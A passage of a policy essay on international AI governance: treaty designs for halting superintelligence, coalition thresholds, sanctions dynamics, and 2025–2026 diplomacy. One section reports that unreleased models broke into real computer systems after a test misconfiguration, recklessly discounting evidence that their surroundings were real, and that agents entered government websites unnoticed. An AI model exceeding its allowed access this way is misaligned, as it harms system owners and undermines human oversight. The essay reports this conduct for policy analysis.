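The middle-power proposal would work alongside a verification system such as MIRI's and would add a way to force reluctant states to join it. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, an earlier paper by the same authors, argues that middle powers have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and can rarely make a superpower stop if they act alone. They could side with one superpower and hope that it respects their independence after it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". This would not protect them if that superpower lost control of its own AI.

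Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider's AI research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, the agreement would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and members could claim a right of self-defence. This would relabel preventive action as pre-emptive and has the same legal weakness as Article XII, because the accused state would not have agreed to the label.

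The agreement would take effect only once its members represented at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population, so a government could sign early without facing an angry superpower almost alone. Members would then practise "escalation in unison", in which the treaty fixes the response to each breach in advance and all members impose it together. The aim is to make penalties predictable and spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

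They also hope the coalition would grow until each superpower could badly damage the other by joining. Racing would then look worse than cooperating, and the last state outside would face the rest of the world alone. This is conceivable, but the coalition would first have to survive a long period in which it annoys the superpowers without being able to compel them.

### Which states could reach 20%?

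The International Monetary Fund and the United Nations estimate that in 2025 world GDP was about $117 trillion and world population about 8.2 billion. The coalition's members would need a combined GDP of about $23.4 trillion and a combined population of about 1.65 billion. In the table below, the "rich group" is the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia. GDP shares use market exchange rates.

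| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| Rich group | 30% | 9% | No |
| Rich group and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| Rich group, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| Rich group, those four and India | 37% | 39% | Yes |

The rich countries best able to pressure the chip industry would easily pass the economic test but fall far short of passing the population test. India would be the most valuable recruit. If it joined the rich countries and later left, the coalition would lose only about 4% of world GDP, but its share of world population would fall from 27% to 9%.

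If the thresholds also determined whether the agreement stayed in force, India could take it out of force by leaving. An American president who wanted to stop the coalition would need to persuade only one government. The largest coalition in the table would still meet the population threshold without India, with 21% of world population, but also losing Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria or Pakistan would take it below 20%. If the European Union left instead, the remaining members would have just under 20% of world GDP, so a change in exchange rates could decide whether the treaty applied.

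The treaty could avoid this by applying the thresholds only at the start. But a coalition that later lost its largest member would still have to impose sanctions it might be too weak to sustain.

The thresholds also measure leverage poorly. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea can do more to slow AI development than much larger countries because of their place in the chip supply chain. A combination of countries can also pass both tests even if its governments would be unwilling to join, and several of those governments depend on American protection or Chinese trade.

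### Pressure on one member at a time

A superpower would do better to concentrate its retaliation on one coalition member at a time than to spread it evenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 equal members each expect a benefit of 5 from staying in the coalition, and that a superpower can inflict total losses of 40. If it spreads the losses evenly, each member loses 2 and stays. If it imposes all 40 on one member and offers to stop when that member leaves, the member will leave, and the superpower can then target another.

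The coalition could hold if the other 19 members each paid the target 2. The target would then lose 2 like everyone else, and all 20 would still be better off staying in. Simultaneous sanctions are therefore not enough to spread the losses from retaliation. Members would also need a compensation fund, and would have to trust one another to pay into it during a trade war.

Defenders of the proposal accept that its first version did not address bilateral pressure. They suggest very heavy penalties for defection, but also say the coalition would need governments deeply convinced of the danger. The penalties might backfire, because a government that feared being trapped would be less willing to sign.

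In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht criticises a plan by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI that appears to be this one. He praises it for stating openly what constraining the superpowers would take, but says the strategy has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". He also doubts that governments short of money and diplomatic influence would commit both to a global mission. He thinks they should concentrate on defending themselves against misuse of AI and strengthening their own economies.

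This criticism has less force because middle-power governments do not all have to believe that AI might escape human control. A superpower that kept control of AI and gained a decisive strategic advantage would also threaten their independence, so a coalition could include governments with either fear. It would lose those that expected an American victory to protect them, probably including some of the countries with the most useful technology.

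The MIRI draft is less exposed to this kind of pressure because the two states best able to apply it would be running the agreement. Most smaller countries would find it hard to refuse them both.

### When a superpower expects to win

Both designs are weakest when a superpower thinks superintelligence is close. The middle-power proposal acknowledges that a government might then endure even complete economic isolation for a chance of total victory. The hope is that sanctions would at least slow the project while members prepared a military threat. Such a threat against the United States or China would be hard to believe, particularly from a country that relied on one of them for its defence.

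Under the MIRI draft, one superpower could ignore the 12 months' notice and restart training. Because members would keep their chips for permitted uses, it might finish before the others could stop it. MIRI estimates that destroying the chips and their supply chain could lengthen the time it would need to a decade or more, but the world would lose the ordinary benefits of existing AI. MIRI expects that the other superpower might also abandon the agreement and race if it doubted that sabotage would succeed. Article XII would then offer little more than the standoff that MAIM describes.

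Good monitoring could make an attack more likely. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that if states can easily see or predict one another's progress, a state that is falling behind will realise that it must act soon or lose everything, and is then likely to attack the leader's AI programme. Inspections give the members of a halt early warning of a breakout, but they would also show each member how little time it had left to act.

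### Automatic penalties and false alarms

Fixed penalties can turn a false alarm into a crisis. Suppose a coalition examines 100 suspicious projects, two of which are real breaches. Its analysts flag 90% of the real breaches and 5% of the innocent projects. On average, they would raise 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about 73% of their alarms would be false. If every alarm triggered sanctions by dozens of countries, most of the sanctions would fall on states that had done nothing wrong. A nuclear-armed state that suddenly faced an embargo might see it as preparation for an attack.

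If another week of inspections cleared nine out of ten innocent projects, the proportion of false alarms would fall to about 21%. This is a good argument for the MIRI draft's five-day reply and its rule that permits members to act but does not require them to. The draft's deadlines are meant to be short enough that members will wait for a ruling before they use force.

The argument for automatic penalties is that governments are more likely to delay or defect if they can choose whether to impose them. If ten governments must all agree, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing promptly, the chance that all ten do so is only about 35%. A superpower facing penalties could improve its odds of avoiding or delaying them by offering one of the governments a trade deal. Each government would also have a good reason not to go first, knowing that the others might back out.

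The best compromise is probably to make mild penalties automatic and require a decision for severe ones, because a coalition can resume chip deliveries after a false alarm but cannot undo a missile strike. The "snapback" of sanctions on Iran in 2025 is a useful model, though Russia and China's refusal to comply shows its limits. The middle-power proposal partly achieves this compromise by making self-defence a right that members may use. But its automatic penalties extend to complete economic isolation, which would be hard to reverse and would hurt the members too.

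### A cartel of states and firms

In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe think a global treaty is out of reach and instead propose their cartel of leading AI states and companies. Its standards for military AI could include separate hardware, watermarks that others can verify, and specific safety procedures. Members would keep developing AI, but each could see more clearly what the others were putting into their weapons.

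The cartel gives companies more reason to take part than either treaty does. Governments might pay more for products that met the standard, shut out those that did not, and help with the cost of compliance. Vaynman and Volpe say that companies have joined restrictive groups for such reasons before. A company in the MIRI coalition, by contrast, would have to give up its most ambitious product.

A cartel would also avoid several of the disputes that could split a treaty coalition. Its members would not have to agree that superintelligence was dangerous, and they could prove that a watermark was missing more easily than that someone intended to build a dangerous system. Countries with doubts could stay outside. But middle powers without a leading AI company might have to accept standards written by others.

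The proposal rests on two assumptions that the treaty drafters would reject. Vaynman and Volpe expect the leading powers to reach major advances at about the same time, so none gains a lead long enough to overturn the international order. They also expect commercial competition to keep breakthroughs fairly public, although the leading laboratories now hold back their strongest models. If both assumptions hold, clearer labels on military AI could prevent some miscalculations, but the labels would not stop a member from losing control of a civilian system.

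## The diplomatic split over advanced AI in 2025 and 2026

Governments have so far argued about much milder measures than those in the draft treaties. In 2025 and 2026 they disagreed over whether advanced AI needed international rules, and over who should check that developers followed them. No government is known to have proposed using force against an AI project.

### Two refusals in Paris

France and India hosted an AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 governments, including China's, signed a closing declaration in favour of open, inclusive, safe and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not sign.

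American Vice President JD Vance said in a speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and warned other governments against AI partnerships with authoritarian states. The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little practical detail on global governance and too little about national security. British officials denied following the United States.

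Taken at face value, these objections were nearly opposite. The US government disliked the idea of international rules, while the UK government wanted a more precise text that took security more seriously. The governments that signed were not united by fear of AI either. France used the summit to announce about €109 billion of private investment in AI. Signing was therefore a poor guide to whether a government thought advanced AI was dangerous.

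The American and Chinese positions moved further apart in 2025. In July China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. China's proposal appealed to countries that wanted a say in the technology, and it required little of Beijing, since nobody had drafted rules that would bind Chinese laboratories.

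### Models that broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, governments received more concrete evidence of danger. Unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into sensitive computer systems over the internet, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

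Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI's agents had also got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that the company did not notice at the time.

The incidents fell well short of showing that an AI system would try to take power from people. Anthropic's models were carrying out tasks people had given them, and human mistakes had let them out. But the incidents were harder to dismiss than a forecast, because the companies admitted to them.

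At the G7 summit in France in June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set AI standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Each then published a plan. They agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed on the US government's role, according to Constantin's *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026).

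In late July more than 1,100 employees of leading technology companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among their employers. Fortune (2026) notes that the employees did not ask any company to slow down yet. By September some of the companies' leaders were publicly calling for slower development while the companies privately discussed a new safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

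A company's warning about its own product is usually worth taking seriously, since it could drive away customers. But AI companies may also benefit from rules that suit their existing practices and from a reputation for building very powerful systems. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, took AI companies' warnings literally. He said that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, his government would have stepped in. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that the warnings led him to call other leaders.

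### The White House accord and a new name for AI

Trump chose voluntary commitments, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the largest AI companies on 29 September 2026. Görgen, a critic of the accord, describes it as a "morally binding" commitment that recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Under the accord, no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties.

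The administration has since added deadlines. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Outside auditors should be more independent than company boards, but the accord does not entitle foreign governments to see the auditors' findings.

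"Super intelligence" in the accord's title means all AI. Trump had used the term at the United Nations earlier that month, and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

This usage could cause confusion in negotiations. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for the far more capable systems that the draft treaties would forbid, but the White House's definition also covers ordinary chatbots. Two governments could both promise to keep super intelligence under control when one had customer service software in mind and the other a halt to frontier training. OpenAI presumably meant the term in its older sense when it called for limits on how powerful superintelligence could become, as described in Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super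 intelligent AI* (2026).

### Støre, Stubb and Carney

Several middle powers wanted more than voluntary promises. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes how Støre texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, about a joint plan. Carney answered within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI rules with President Emmanuel Macron of France, whose government was asking the Security Council to take up the subject.

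Carney proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. He used to chair the Financial Stability Board, through which the major economies coordinate financial regulation, and the name suggests he had that board in mind. The board's decisions are not legally binding, and it relies on national regulators to carry them out. A similar body for AI would be much easier to create than the inspectorate in MIRI's draft treaty, but it could do little about a government that ignored it.

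On 21 September, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a short statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Citing AI systems that had recently got around test safeguards and entered real systems, they made three requests:

- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
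- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region to obtain scientific expertise.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

Leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed the first version, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A 21st country had joined by the next day, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The first 20 countries have roughly 15% of world output and 6% of world population, so they would have missed both thresholds in the draft treaty for middle powers.

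In the third request, Støre and Stubb do not specify who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, or what states could do about it after meeting. The Security Council left much the same questions open over Iraq in 2002. But a text that answered these questions would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

### From the Security Council to Paris again

The Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September. On 9 November, Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. The resulting declaration listed the Council's meeting among the efforts that had helped prepare for cooperation, but cited no Council decision.

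Signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down the models they controlled, including during training and internal use. Including these stages is important because the leading companies use their strongest models internally before they release them, if they release them at all.

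The Dutch government lists nine national signatories to the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and Britain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only six, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. The signatories had set no shared limit on how much risk a developer could take.

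If the Dutch list is right, Britain's 2025 objection now looks more sincere. The new declaration covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control, the kind of security questions Britain had found missing. Britain also had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wanted to broker a global AI agreement.

Canada was also looking for partners in Europe. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) reports that Canadian foreign policy experts urged Canada and the EU to outline a Middle Power Charter before their summit in Montreal that autumn. The charter would help them protect their independence and cooperate on essential technologies. Those aims are more about reducing dependence on other countries than restraining frontier AI, although Tapscott wanted global AI governance included.

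### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, saw the meeting as a step towards a more pragmatic dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure that the newly announced channels would achieve much.

In September Xi came to Washington for three days. The two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. It was also unclear what each country would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026)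 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The announced terms did not limit what either country could build.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The incident channel could be quite useful for this. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack, though China would still have to decide whether to believe it. The channel would help much less with suspicions of secret training, because a government hiding a project could deny it.

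The United States did not want the talks to lead to an agreement on international control. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

Trump and Xi disagreed again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). It is unclear whether officials had held the promised exchange by then. That week Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

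Xi's words closely resemble those of Støre and Stubb, who wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". But China had not signed their paper by 22 September, and it did not join the Paris declaration in November. A government can support human control without giving foreign evaluators access to its laboratories, and Xi is not known to have offered such access.

### Why the governments disagree

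One reason is unequal access to evidence. The United States can demand information from the companies on its territory, and British government testers have examined Anthropic's models closely enough to report an incident of their own. Most of the governments that signed the Støre-Stubb paper have to rely on what the companies publish, which helps explain why they asked for independent evaluation. Unequal access does not explain American policy, because the United States probably has the best access to unreleased models and is still among the countries least willing to accept international rules.

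Economic stakes explain more of the split. Leaders and aides told Zeff and colleagues they thought the US government was reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was driving American growth and share prices. Few middle powers have a frontier laboratory, so strict testing would cost them much less than it would cost the United States.

The threshold rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mandatory testing has a 20% chance of preventing a disaster that would do 100 units of harm to any country. Norway would lose 1 unit by accepting the tests, so its threshold for signing is a disaster probability of 1 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or 0.05. The United States would lose 15, because its companies would slow down while China's might not, so its threshold is 0.75. If both governments put the probability of disaster at 0.3, only Norway signs. If China accepted the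 same tests and others could verify this, the American loss might fall to 5 and the threshold to 0.25, and the United States would sign too. Norway's signature is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than an American one would be.

The middle powers depend on American technology, and Brookings argues that by working together they can keep some control over the technology they use. In June, an American directive cut partner governments off from Anthropic's newest models. The dispute over the war in Iran had already strained some of these governments' relations with Washington. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, argues that the middle powers need a way around Washington. An international body would give them more influence as well as more safety.

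But dependence also makes middle powers cautious. The Netherlands, ASML's home country, signed both the Støre-Stubb paper and the Paris declaration, but neither text contains a threat to withhold anything. The American companies have a trust problem too, because they asked for global rules under American leadership. In June, Li (2026) observed in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules.

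Washington and Beijing also distrust each other's motives. In a memo described in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Kratsios alleged that Chinese organisations were stealing American companies' most advanced AI on a huge scale. American officials therefore have reason to worry that Chinese inspectors would take secrets home. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected the United States to tighten its controls anyway.

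The Trump administration is willing to join some coalitions on AI. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The administration was willing to coordinate with allies against a rival, but not to sign a text about the dangers of AI that would also apply to American companies.

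### A lead first, or an agreement first?

Trump has put beating China above everything else in the AI race, as Berkowitz notes. A serious argument for putting the US lead before negotiations is that a large lead gives developers time for safety work. If a new system needs six more months of work to be safe, developers who are nine months ahead of their rivals can do that work and still be first. Developers who are three months ahead would fall behind if they did it, so they will be tempted to skip it.

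A lead might also produce a better agreement. Inspectors cannot yet reliably detect dangerous AI research, and an American laboratory that cheated would have to worry about journalists, courts and its own employees. A Chinese laboratory might find cheating easier, so a weak agreement signed now could restrain the United States more than China. China might accept intrusive inspections only once it was convinced that it could not win. Supporters can point to the 1980s, when the United States put new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks, but in 1987 it signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and allowed inspectors to verify this.

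That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the United States deployed its new missiles in response to Soviet ones already in place. It was negotiating from a position closer to equality than to a commanding lead.

Raschka's estimate of about three months suggests that the lead in AI may also be too small to use in this way. A longer lead would raise the commitment problem again, because China would have more reason to doubt that a much stronger United States would keep its promises, and the United States would have less reason to make any. If loss of control is the main danger, the leading country will reach it first.

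Using a lead for safety also requires all the leading American companies to slow down together. At the end of November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company's pause achieves very little while its competitors continue, and the White House accord does not require them to stop.

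The American argument is therefore a good reason to refuse to sign limits that nobody can verify, but not to put off developing verification. The United States would need verification for any deal it eventually made from a position of strength. The employees who signed the July statement asked for roughly this work, and Washington could agree to it without slowing its companies now.

Burnham hopes to reach a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, when he will face the American request to leave AI alone. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis. The break-ins of 2026 led more than 20 governments to sign a statement, but neither the United States nor China agreed to outside inspection.
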